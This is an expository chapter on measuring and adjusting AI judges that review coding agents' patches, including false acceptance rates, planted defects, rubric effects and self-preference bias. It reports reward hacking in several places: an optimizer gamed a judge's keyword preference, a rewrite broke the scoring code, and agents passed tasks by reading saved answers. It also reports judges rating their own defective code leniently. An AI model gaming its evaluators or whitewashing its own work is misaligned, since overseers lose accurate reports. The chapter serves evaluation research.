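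Acceptance by a maintainer doesn't prove that code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged patches that coding agents wrote to make programs faster. Nine of them either didn't improve performance significantly or made it worse. For 17 of the 28 patches that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the patch helped.

Evaluators need a third reference besides tests and maintainers, such as later bug fixes, to account for defects that appear only after release. However, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cautions in its title that "measurement choices decide the verdict" on what happens to agents' code.

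Each reference could lead to a different verdict on the corrected coupon patch. The patch passes a test that uses a coupon on its last valid day, but a maintainer might still reject it because the project already has a function for comparing dates. Nobody may notice that the shop's dates and its server use different time zones until customers complain that their coupons expired a few hours early.

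## Experiments on making an evaluator stricter or more lenient

Once a team has chosen a reference, it can measure its evaluator's two error rates and try to change them. Most adjustments lower one rate and raise the other, but reliable evidence from running the code can lower both.

### A calibration procedure

Rajasekaran's method of reading logs and rewriting the prompt finds individual mistakes, but it doesn't measure how common they are. A fuller procedure has six steps.

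1. Take a random sample of the generator's recent submissions, including both accepted and rejected ones.
2. Label each submission correct or defective without looking at the evaluator's verdict. Someone who knows that the evaluator rejected a patch will probably search it harder for faults.
3. Calculate the false acceptance rate (f) from the defective submissions and the false rejection rate (r) from the correct ones.
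4. Choose a threshold from the costs of the two mistakes. If the evaluator answers only yes or no, compare several prompts instead.
5. Measure both rates again on submissions that played no part in the tuning.
6. Repeat the procedure when the generator or the evaluator changes.

People will disagree about some labels in the second step. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) recommends grouping items by how much people agree on them. Within each group, the team compares how well the evaluator and one left-out panel member each match the rest of the panel.

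The fifth step matters because tuning can fit the judge too closely to the sample. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) tuned a code-quality judge on 15 directories until it gave the reference score for 80% of them. With the same prompt, it matched the reference on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Engineers had scored the 15 directories, but a model calibrated to their scores had labeled the other 39, so this difference in labeling may account for part of the drop.

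A new kind of task is also a reason to recalibrate an evaluator. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models score their own and each other's answers on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge, with an average score of about 9.0 out of 10, compared with 8.2 for the whole panel. On MindEval, which simulates mental-health support sessions, its average was 3.5 out of 5, slightly below the panel's 3.6. Zhu and colleagues call it one of the harshest judges there, though it still gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average of 4.7. Neither benchmark involves agents' code, but an evaluator calibrated on bug fixes could likewise be more lenient or stricter on new features.

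### How many defective submissions

Suppose an evaluator accepts about 10% of defective submissions, and a team wants to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives the number of defective submissions it needs:

n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / margin² = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05² ≈ 138

Correct submissions don't count towards the 138 because they provide no information about f. If one submission in ten is defective, the team must label about 1,380 submissions to find 138 defective ones. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 defective submissions, which would give a margin of 13 points.

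The formula doesn't work when the evaluator makes no mistakes in the sample, because it gives a margin of zero. The Codex agent in Farrag's experiment accepted none of 157 buggy programs, but a more suitable method gives a 95% interval with an upper limit of 2.4%. The formula also assumes that submissions are independent. Ten patches for one task tend to be similarly easy or hard to judge, so they provide less information than ten patches for different tasks.

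An evaluator's verdict on a program can also change when the prompt stays the same. Farrag's reviewers judged some programs twice under the same prompt, and 28 of 167 initial rejections of supposedly correct programs became acceptances. Small differences between prompts are therefore weak evidence when a team calibrates on one verdict per submission.

### Planting defects

A team can avoid much of this labeling by planting defects in code that it knows to be correct. In 1972 Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed *error seeding* to estimate how many bugs a program still contains. Suppose a team secretly adds 20 errors, and its testers find 15 of them, or three quarters, along with 6 natural errors. If the testers are equally good at finding both kinds, those 6 are also three quarters of the natural errors, so the program had 8 natural errors and 2 remain.

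*Mutation testing*, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in 1978, measures how well a set of tests catches planted defects. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as `<` to `<=`, and counts how many copies fail the tests. A team can test an evaluator by submitting the altered copies for review, and the share accepted estimates f. Some changes don't affect behavior, so the team must first confirm that each copy fails on a valid input.

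Mills's estimate is too low if planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. If the six natural errors that the testers found in the example were only half of the 12 present, six would remain. The same problem makes an evaluator's false acceptance rate look too low when it is measured with planted errors. In Mahmud's experiment on circuit designs, models missed natural bugs three times as often as planted ones.

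Natural defects may be harder to find partly because many of them are omissions. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 at SWE-bench tasks. Of the 101 defective attempts, 76 left out something the task needed, 16 changed no code and 9 broke something that had worked. One patch was supposed to make Django reject any value other than true or false in a certain database query. It checked whether the value was in `(True, False)`, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch still accepted 1. To find this defect, a reviewer has to think of a case that the patch doesn't mention.

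Teams can plant omissions too. Guo and colleagues deleted one necessary piece from each of 34 correct patches. Reviewers with automatically prepared notes caught missing imports, but they caught only 27% of deleted branches when the remaining code still ran. The estimate of f therefore depends heavily on which defects a team plants. A team that plants defects should keep some natural ones in the sample and report the two rates separately.

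### Changing the instructions

Strict instructions make evaluators stricter. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes four models that judged safety cases under a strict rubric and then a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, and at least 99% of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". Verdicts on ambiguous cases changed most often. In code review, asking evaluators for explanations and fixes mostly increased rejections, so *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* treats the prompt as a way to control bias rather than a guaranteed way to improve accuracy.

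Wahi tried to make the code-quality judge more accurate by rewriting its rubric. The new rubric tightened the definitions to counter leniency, capped the scores of code with known defects such as memory leaks, and added a step-by-step check. The share of reference scores that the judge matched fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Wahi then left the rubric alone and made the judge give its reasons before its score, which raised the share to 51.9%.

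The differences are small. The version that scored 51.9% gained only three directories over the original's 46.3%, and Wahi ran each version once. Agreement with a score also doesn't show how the two error rates changed. But the last result agrees with Mahmud's finding that models which answer briefly judge more accurately when they reason first.

Itemized rubrics can make evaluators more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) compared three judges on outputs from 32 models and found that sharing only a rubric's structure restored 62% of the judges' total agreement. They warn that judges can agree because they rely on the same superficial features. The content of the items matters more. In Shi and colleagues' study, engineers' edits to the requirements prevented most of the judge's false rejections.

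The evidence on worked examples is weaker. Rajasekaran used them but did not measure error rates. The judges in a National University of Singapore study, described below, all had a worked example in their prompt, and most still accepted over three quarters of the bad output. The study did not test the prompt without the example, so the judges might have done even worse without it.

An evaluator's strictness can also change while its instructions stay the same. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three models to check correct solutions to mathematics problems. Some conversations already included an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. This exchange lowered the false rejection rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points, compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, across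 all 15 combinations of model and wording. The criterion (c) moved towards leniency. They found no change in discrimination (d′), although their test for it was less sensitive.

For one model, the earlier exchange lowered false rejections by 3.6 points, while an explicit instruction to be lenient lowered them by 1.8. An evaluator that reviews several rounds of repair in one conversation may therefore become more lenient. A team should either calibrate it under those conditions or start a new session for each review.

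### Letting the evaluator see test results

Test results give an evaluator new evidence, which can help it tell correct programs from buggy ones, but only if the evidence bears on the doubtful case. Farrag's reviewers improved only slightly when they saw the results of the examples printed in the task. For programs labeled correct, 96 rejections became acceptances, but 57 acceptances became rejections. For buggy programs, 22 acceptances became rejections and 5 rejections became acceptances. The results didn't help Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately. Its rejection rate for correct programs was 2.4 percentage points higher when it saw the results.

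Guo and colleagues tested how stronger evidence affects reviews of real patches. Six reviewers, all smaller or older models than GPT-5.4, judged patches written by GPT-5.4 and could answer "accept", "reject" or "uncertain". When they saw only the patch, they rejected almost no correct work but missed many defects. For example, GPT-4.1 rejected 27% of the defective patches in an early sample.

The reviewers then received unchecked notes that matched the changes to the task's requirements and suggested what might be missing. In another condition, they saw the results of the benchmark's official tests. The table shows what share of the 90 defective patches and of the 32 correct patches the reviewers rejected.

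| Reviewer | Defective, unchecked notes | Correct, unchecked notes | Defective, test results | Correct, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With unchecked notes, the reviewers rejected correct patches almost as often as defective ones. The notes gave them reasons to suspect a patch but no way to tell which suspicions were justified. Test results solved this problem for five of the six reviewers.

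However, the same official tests had determined which patches counted as correct, so these reviewers only had to read the answer they were given. Guo and colleagues present the result as an upper limit on what better evidence could achieve. Even with this evidence, Qwen-2.5 72B rejected almost half of the correct patches. In a related test, small models sometimes wrote that the official tests had failed when the evidence showed they had passed. When a test determines whether a patch is correct, ordinary software should read the result and apply the verdict.

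A team reviewing new work has no official tests, so Guo and colleagues also tried generated ones. A model wrote a test from the task and the patch, and the system kept the test only if it failed on the old code. The system then ran the test on the patched code, accepting the patch if the test passed and rejecting it if the test failed. Simple automatic checks ran first, and Llama-3.1 8B judged any patches still undecided.

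This system rejected 76% of the defective patches and 66% of the correct ones. Llama accounted for 19 of the 21 wrongful rejections. When a generated test failed, the patch was defective 82% of the time. A passing test was weak evidence that a patch was correct, since only 30% of the patches that passed were correct, compared with about 26% of all patches.

### Votes and vetoes

A panel of judges can be stricter or more lenient than any one of its members, depending on the rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose three judges make independent mistakes, each with r = 5% and f = 20%. A majority vote lowers r to 0.7% and f to 10.4%. If any judge can veto a submission, f falls to 0.8%, but r rises to 14.3%. Real judges share many mistakes, so combining them helps less than this.

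The Singapore study, reported in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), used 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback on the programs, and the same 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labeled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

Most of the judges rejected less than 4% of the valid feedback but accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 46.5% of the invalid feedback, but it rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback, the most of any judge. Its d′, the signal-detection measure of sensitivity, is about 1.07, almost the same as that of a judge that rejects 4% of the valid feedback and accepts 75% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter than such a judge but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

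A majority vote of the 14 judges accepted 81% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any item that at least four judges voted against lowered this to 69%, but also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers needed labeled data to choose the threshold of four. Letting a single judge veto an item would have caught more invalid feedback, but it could have rejected up to 42% of the valid feedback, because the judges unanimously approved only 58% of it. It would also have missed more than a quarter of the invalid items, which no judge caught.

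Unreadable answers can also count as votes. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or did not match the feedback they were supposed to judge. The majority rule required eight votes for "valid", so every missing verdict worked against the feedback.

The judges in this study assessed comments on beginners' programs, and they had a corrected version of the program and test results to check against. This is closer to checking a reviewer's comments before posting them than to deciding whether an agent's patch works. The models are also older than Farrag's, which accepted only about 1% of buggy programs. The study shows that judges can be very lenient, but its rates don't apply to judges that decide whether to accept patches.

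A benchmark can use several judges without paying for all of them to score every answer. Zhu and colleagues rotate five judges through the answers, so that each scores an equal share. In simulations on MT-Bench with five judgements per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model 51% of the time, compared with 20% under rotation. Rotation evens out the differences between judges but can't remove leniency they all share. It would suit a gate poorly, because whether a patch passed could depend on which judge scored it.

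### Correcting the estimate

Jain and colleagues also corrected the judges' pass rates statistically. They applied the pass-rate equation to every pairing of a generator and a judge. With 14 of each, this gives 196 equations and only 42 unknowns, which are each generator's share of valid feedback and each judge's two error rates.

Without human labels, the regression's maximum error in estimating the share of valid feedback averaged 15.8 percentage points, even though it had more equations than unknowns. If every judge is lenient, high pass rates can look like evidence of good generators. Jain and colleagues therefore penalized regression solutions that disagreed with the labels. With labels for one generator, the regression matched the best voting method, and with labels for five, its maximum error fell to 1.2 points.

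That "maximum" is less demanding than it sounds. Calibrating on five of the six labeled generators left only one to test each time, so 1.2 points is the average error over six tests. The data are also a fairly easy test of the regression because the generators were similar, with five of the six producing between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback. The regression did better than guessing that each generator matched the average of the other five, which would have been wrong by 2.3 points on average.

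The correction improves the estimate of how good a generator is, but it doesn't change any individual verdict, and the regression can't identify defective patches that a judge has accepted. The method is therefore useful for comparing generators but not for deciding which patches to merge.

### Training an evaluator to give reliable probabilities

A team that trains its own evaluator can try to improve both its discrimination and its probability calibration. Shum and colleagues did this with SWE-RM, a model that scores coding agents' attempts at repository tasks. They trained it on attempts labeled by running tests, so any errors in the tests carried over into its training. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between the scores and the share of attempts that were correct.

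More training data improved calibration. A version trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.48, about seven times that of a version trained on 100,000. The proportion of successful attempts in the training data also mattered. For attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the calibration error was 0.08 with two successes for every failure and 0.35 with one success for every eight failures. A likely reason is that a model trained mostly on failures learns to predict failure. The proportion had much less effect on how well the evaluator ranked attempts, with AUC falling from 0.81 to 0.78.

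For the same reason, an evaluator that is well calibrated for one generator may be poorly calibrated for another. Suppose a score of 0.8 is accurate for a generator that is right half the time. If a new generator is right 80% of the time and the evidence behind the score is as strong as before, that score should rise to about 0.94. A team that kept its old scores and threshold would reject work it should accept.

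The finished model had a calibration error of 0.05 and an AUC of 0.78 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash. Using it to pick the best of 32 attempts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 51.6% to 62.0%. But if the scores of correct and defective attempts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.78 means that with a cutoff halfway between the two average scores, the model would wrongly accept about 29% of defective attempts and wrongly reject the same share of correct ones.

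Shum and colleagues also used SWE-RM's scores in reinforcement learning. An agent trained on both these scores and test results solved 54.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone.

### Optimizing code against a lenient evaluator

An evaluator's error rates can become outdated when a team trains the generator, or rewrites its prompt, to earn better verdicts. Suppose an evaluator misses every memory leak but catches every other defect. If leaks make up 10% of defects, then f is 10%. Optimization gradually removes the other defects, because they lead to rejection, but leaves the leaks. Eventually every remaining defect is a leak, and f is 100%. An evaluator that missed 10% of each kind of defect at random would still penalize most leaks.

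Wahi found that a judge of code quality was consistently lenient in this way. One service reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave a 4 to a program that contained passwords and silently discarded errors, and described its error handling as defensive.

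Wahi's clearest example of exploitation comes from contract review. One model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a second model, which reviewed the contracts, and kept the versions that scored best. It found that the judge favored certain keywords, so it added an instruction to begin every explanation with them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewing model became no better at finding problems in contracts. Wahi doesn't report a run that optimized code against the lenient code judge, so exploitation of that judge is only an inference.

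Optimization can also exploit the software around the judge. In an early prototype, a rewrite replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's answers became unreadable. The scoring program silently substituted a 3 for each missing score. Those 3s were closer to the reference scores than the judge's real scores had been, so the optimization loop adopted the broken prompt as an improvement.

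Wahi's later system lets mechanical checks overrule the approving model and reverses any change that lowers measured performance. Over about 50 rounds, it blocked or reversed 13 changes. The model had approved six of them before tests showed they made performance worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The system also includes test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. Wahi got the idea from a faulty case that agents had passed by reading saved answers. The agents scored 100% on that set of contract tasks, but 68.1% once they lost access to the files.

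## Do models go easy on their own code?

When a single model writes code and then judges it, the judge may favor the code from the start, without any optimization.

Suppose the model that wrote `expiry <= today` also reviews the coupon patch. It might accept the patch because the names, structure and comments are the kind it would write itself. If the review takes place in the conversation that produced the patch, the model might also rate it higher because it is presented as the model's own work, which researchers call *self-attribution bias*. Or the model might misinterpret the task the same way both times. If it treats a coupon marked 31 May as expired from the start of that day, it would write `<=` and then accept it in review.

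*Self-preference* is an evaluator's tendency to overrate its own output more than it overrates comparable output from others. It could come from a preference for familiar style or from a repeated misunderstanding, such as a wrong idea of what an expiry date means, and most measurements can't separate the two. Reviewing a patch in a new session removes it from the model's own earlier turn, but doesn't change the code's style or correct the misunderstanding.

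### Twelve judges and their own programs

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models write programs for 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They turned the benchmark's 5,685 hidden tests into yes-or-no criteria. Each model then judged whether the programs from all twelve models, including its own, met each criterion for the problem. The prompt did not identify the model that wrote the program. The researchers checked the verdicts against the real test results.

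Their measure compares two false acceptance rates:

ratio = f on the judge's own programs / average f on unrelated models' programs

Here f is the share of failed tests that the judge marks as passed, and "unrelated" excludes models from the judge's own family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Dividing by the rate for unrelated models keeps a judge that is lenient toward all models from appearing to favor its own code. Llama 4 Scout, for example, wrongly passed 79% of its own failed tests, but also 68% of other models'.

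| Judge | Accuracy | f, own programs | f, unrelated programs | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | +36.1 | 20.15 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | +16.6 | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | +13.0 | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | +15.7 | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% | 67.8% | +11.4 | 1.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | −1.8 | 0.97 |
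| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1.3 | 0.83 |

Eight of the twelve judges had a ratio reliably above 1. The other four, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 235B, showed no clear self-preference.

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each wrongly passed 38% of their own failed tests, but the ratio of that rate to the rate for unrelated programs is about twelve times higher for GPT-5, because it hardly ever wrongly passed unrelated programs. A judge that wrongly passed 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of other models' would also have a ratio of 20, and few teams would need to worry about it. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show that GPT-5's 38% rate is a real problem.

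GPT-5 was 97% accurate when judging its own programs, but it missed 128 of their 337 test failures, or 38%. Its accuracy was still high because the programs passed about 94% of the tests, so the missed failures made up only about 2% of its verdicts.

Pombal and colleagues' 95% interval for the ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is too narrow because they calculated it as if every test were independent. One wrong program can fail many tests, and a judge that mistakes it for a correct program will probably pass it on all of them. The 38% is also a rate per test. A gate that checked every test this way would accept a defective program only if it missed all the failures, so its false acceptance rate for whole programs could be lower.

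### Hard to judge, whoever wrote it

A strong model's mistakes may be harder to see. A weak model's program might crash on the first input, while GPT-5's might fail only on an unusual one. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by the twelve judges' average accuracy in assessing them. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs where the judges' average accuracy was below 70%, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B. The researchers then recalculated the ratio within each group.

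| Judge | 50–60% average accuracy | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Difficulty explains part of GPT-5's result. Its ratio is below 20 in every difficulty group, and on the easiest programs it missed none of its own failures. For GPT-OSS 120B, the ratios in the two hardest groups are statistically indistinguishable from 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio stays near its overall value, though the figure for the easiest group is very uncertain.

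But these groups show how hard a program is to judge on average across twelve judges, and a program built on a misreading of the problem is hardest to judge for the model that misread it. A narrower comparison uses only tests that two models' programs both failed. On 209 such tests for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own program about 5.5 times as often as Claude's, with an interval of 3.1 to 12.8. General difficulty can't explain that gap, but a repeated misunderstanding still could. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so GPT-5 might notice Claude's mistake while repeating its own.

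The case for blaming difficulty is stronger in older experiments, many of which had judges choose between two answers. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a judge's estimate of its own win rate exceeded the estimate made by three stronger models. By this measure, the tiny Qwen2.5 0.5B overstated its success at answering general requests by 41.7 percentage points when it competed with Llama 3.1 70B. But a judge that guesses will award itself about half the wins however bad its answers are, so guessing could produce a gap this large without any self-preference.

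Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, propose an *evaluator quality baseline* to detect guessing. On questions where the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's, they measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer anyway. Then they replace the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and measure again. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference. On the same general requests, Qwen2.5 0.5B was guessing, since it voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' inferior answers just as often.

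Roytburg and colleagues also applied the baseline to Python problems from MBPP+. On average, eleven judges gave their own wrong programs a 33% chance of winning against correct ones and other models' wrong programs about 28%, so only four or five points were self-preference. The excess was statistically significant for seven of the eleven judges and was largest for Qwen2.5 72B, at 10.3 points. Across nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

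We can't conclude that 90% of GPT-5's self-preference on LiveCodeBench is spurious. The LiveCodeBench ratio already compares a judge's errors on its own programs with its errors on other models' programs, and the comparison on jointly failed tests is similar to the evaluator quality baseline. The judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested on code were also much older and weaker, mostly from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The small effects in those judges agree better with the results of Crupi and colleagues, who found only a negligible effect in one older model.

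### Style or a repeated mistake

Evidence that style causes the remaining self-preference is mixed. Pombal and colleagues asked nine of their judges to identify their own programs. The combined ratio was 1.88 when a judge recognized its own program and 0.72 when it did not. This could mean that judges favor programs they recognize, or that they claim programs as their own because they find them convincing.

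Familiar wording doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model. If predictability were the only cause, self-preference should disappear among programs of similar perplexity, but the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity for each judge.

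Rewriting answers in a common style may reduce a model's bias toward its own, at least in chat. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both competitors' answers this way, Llama 3.1 8B overstated its own win rate by 7.2 percentage points, down from 18.7. Their measure doesn't exclude guessing, so the drop might be partly because rewriting brought the two models' answers closer in quality. The equivalent for code would be to standardize names, comments and layout before the review, but this might make evaluators more lenient, as renaming variables usually did in Moon and colleagues' experiments.

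### Judging a patch in the conversation that produced it

Self-attribution bias is easier to isolate than self-preference, because an experimenter can keep the code the same and move it to a different place in the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) did this with patches that models had written for SWE-bench tasks. In the baseline, a model rated a patch's correctness in a new conversation that included the patch in the user's message. In a second setup, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In another, the patch appeared as the model's earlier message and the user then asked for a rating, as a developer might ask a coding agent to check its work. SWE-bench's tests determined which patches were correct.

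The researchers report discrimination as AUROC, which is another name for AUC.

| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC | Correct–defective pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 1% |
| Same response that produced it | 0.89 | 11% |
| Later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 | 8% |

Ratings rose much more for defective patches than for correct ones, so the ratings of the two groups moved closer together. No threshold can fully restore the original performance, although a higher one could have corrected a general increase in leniency that raised both groups by similar amounts.

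The effect depended on who had actually written the code. When the researchers inserted another model's patch into the conversation as if the judge had written it, AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across pairs of author and judge models, the inflation was largest when both were the same model. A team that calibrates its evaluator on stored patches from other sources could therefore measure excellent discrimination, then get much worse results when a coding agent rates its own work at the end of a task.

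Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of reasoning before it rated the security risk of its own code, and more reasoning didn't consistently reduce its bias toward that code. Models were also more willing to approve insecure patches when the conversation presented the patches as their own work.

An AUROC of 0.99 is suspiciously high for reviewing repository patches without running them. SWE-RM, which Shum and colleagues trained for a similar job, reached 0.78. Most of the defective patches in this experiment must have been easy to recognize, at least in a fresh conversation, so the baseline and the size of the drop could both differ on harder work. The experiment also used short, simple exchanges. A real coding agent may have hundreds of earlier steps in its conversation, including test results that could improve or worsen its judgement.

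### Telling the judge who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a judge who wrote a patch affected its risk ratings much less than placing the patch in the judge's own earlier turn. In new conversations, they told the judge that it had written an insecure patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. A model's average ratings in the three cases typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

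Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, and all ten then rated the sets. Every model chose from the same prewritten sentences, so writing style could not reveal which model had made a set. But the choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 51% of the time, five times the rate of chance.

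When the sets were unlabeled, seven of the ten judges rated their own higher on average. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. The remaining self-preference was effectively zero, at 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

Judges rated a set 0.43 points higher when the prompt described it as "your own selection" than when it described it as the work of "another language model". The true author made no detectable difference. Six judges raised their ratings for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its ratings, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

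The two sets of results on labels differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a scale from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of the range of a scale from 0 to 10. Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, and the label raised the overall rating by 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 2% of the range. An effect of that size could easily be present in the code experiment. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of wording weak because they compare it with the much larger effect of position.

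A label saying who wrote the work probably also has more influence on ratings of qualities that can't be proved, such as the originality of a set of story elements, than on factual judgements, such as whether a patch lets an attacker run commands. In the research proposals, labeling work as the judge's own raised the ratings for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered the rating for feasibility, which is arguably a more factual question. Chae and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result extends to tasks with verifiable answers.

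Labels might influence judgments of code quality more than judgments of correctness, because quality is partly a matter of taste. *Bias in the Loop* tested code evaluators with cues that included authority, provenance and the judge's own authorship, and found their verdicts highly sensitive to prompt cues in general. Leaving the author's name out of the prompt removes one such cue and has no drawback.

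Self-preference disappeared from the unlabeled ratings, which is consistent with the LiveCodeBench results. The story task was designed to remove writing style, and it had no right answers, so a judge had no errors to overlook. Code, however, can have both a recognizable style and a mistake that its author doesn't understand.

### What a new session changes

Judging the code in a new session can remove the effect of position, and in Khullar and colleagues' experiment this alone restored near-perfect discrimination. A new session also hides the generator's reasoning and avoids the leniency that Mazaheri and Mazaheri measured after an earlier repair.

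The benefit of reviewing in a new session may be small when the mistakes are not really the model's own. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them, either in a new session or with the full history of the work. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that are reported. New sessions scored 28.6% and same-session reviews 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. For the ten programs alone, the scores were 40.7% and 37.0%.

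A review in a new session and a single review in the same session each found about 1.4 of the five errors on average, but the new session produced fewer false alarms, 3.1 per item instead of 4.2. Reviewing a second time in the same session gave an F1 of 21.7%, which was statistically significantly worse than the new session's score. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes that the new-session and single same-session reviews also differed in whether the reviewer could see the original request. A reviewer who can't see the request may miss faults that depend on what the user asked for.

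Song's result also depends on excluding one of the three same-session runs, whose records Song could not verify. That run had scored much lower than the other two, and including it would have made the advantage of a new session statistically significant.

When nobody has asked for a review, models can be much less likely to correct an error in their own turn than the same error in a user's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 models the same wrong answers, mostly in mathematics, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response. The models corrected the errors 64.5% less often in their own response. At that rate, a model that corrected 80% of the user's errors would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own turn. Appending "Wait" to the wrong answer removed most of the gap, which suggests that the models could recognize the errors but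 tended to carry on without checking. A request for a review might have a similar effect, so the gap probably overstates the leniency of a model told to look for faults.

By contrast, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of errors that models had made naturally when Tsui presented those errors as someone else's work. The models were older and had no separate reasoning stage, and none of the tasks involved code, so current coding agents may do much better. But the difference from the planted errors is what one would expect if a model's natural mistakes often come from missing knowledge.

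GPT-5's 38% also reflects errors that remain in a new session, since the LiveCodeBench judges read every program in a fresh prompt with no author named. This seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that models in new conversations could tell good patches from defective ones almost perfectly. The most likely explanation is that most of their defective patches contained careless mistakes that a second look exposed, while most of GPT-5's few failures on LiveCodeBench were on problems that it had misjudged or could not solve.

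In a new session, the model that wrote the coupon patch would see `<=` without the reasoning that led to it, and might well notice that valid coupons fail on their last day. But if it still treats a coupon marked 31 May as expiring at the start of that day, running the code won't help, because it will write a test that expects the coupon to fail that morning, and the defective patch will pass.

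## Does a different model make a better reviewer?

In *cross-model review*, one model reviews code written by another, usually from a different developer. The second model might catch a mistake that the first would miss even when reviewing its own code in a new session. For example, if the first model's patch makes a coupon marked 31 May expire before midnight that day, the second might treat the coupon as valid until midnight and reject the patch. Cross-model review won't help if the second model misreads expiry dates in the same way, or if it is a worse reviewer.

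### How shared misses add up

Suppose two reviewers each accept 10% of defective submissions, and code goes through only if both accept it. Out of 1,000 defective submissions, each reviewer misses 100. If both miss the same 100, all of them get through and the second reviewer adds nothing. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer catches 90 of the 100 the first missed, and ten get through.

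Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of defects that both reviewers miss. With false acceptance rates f₁ and f₂, it is

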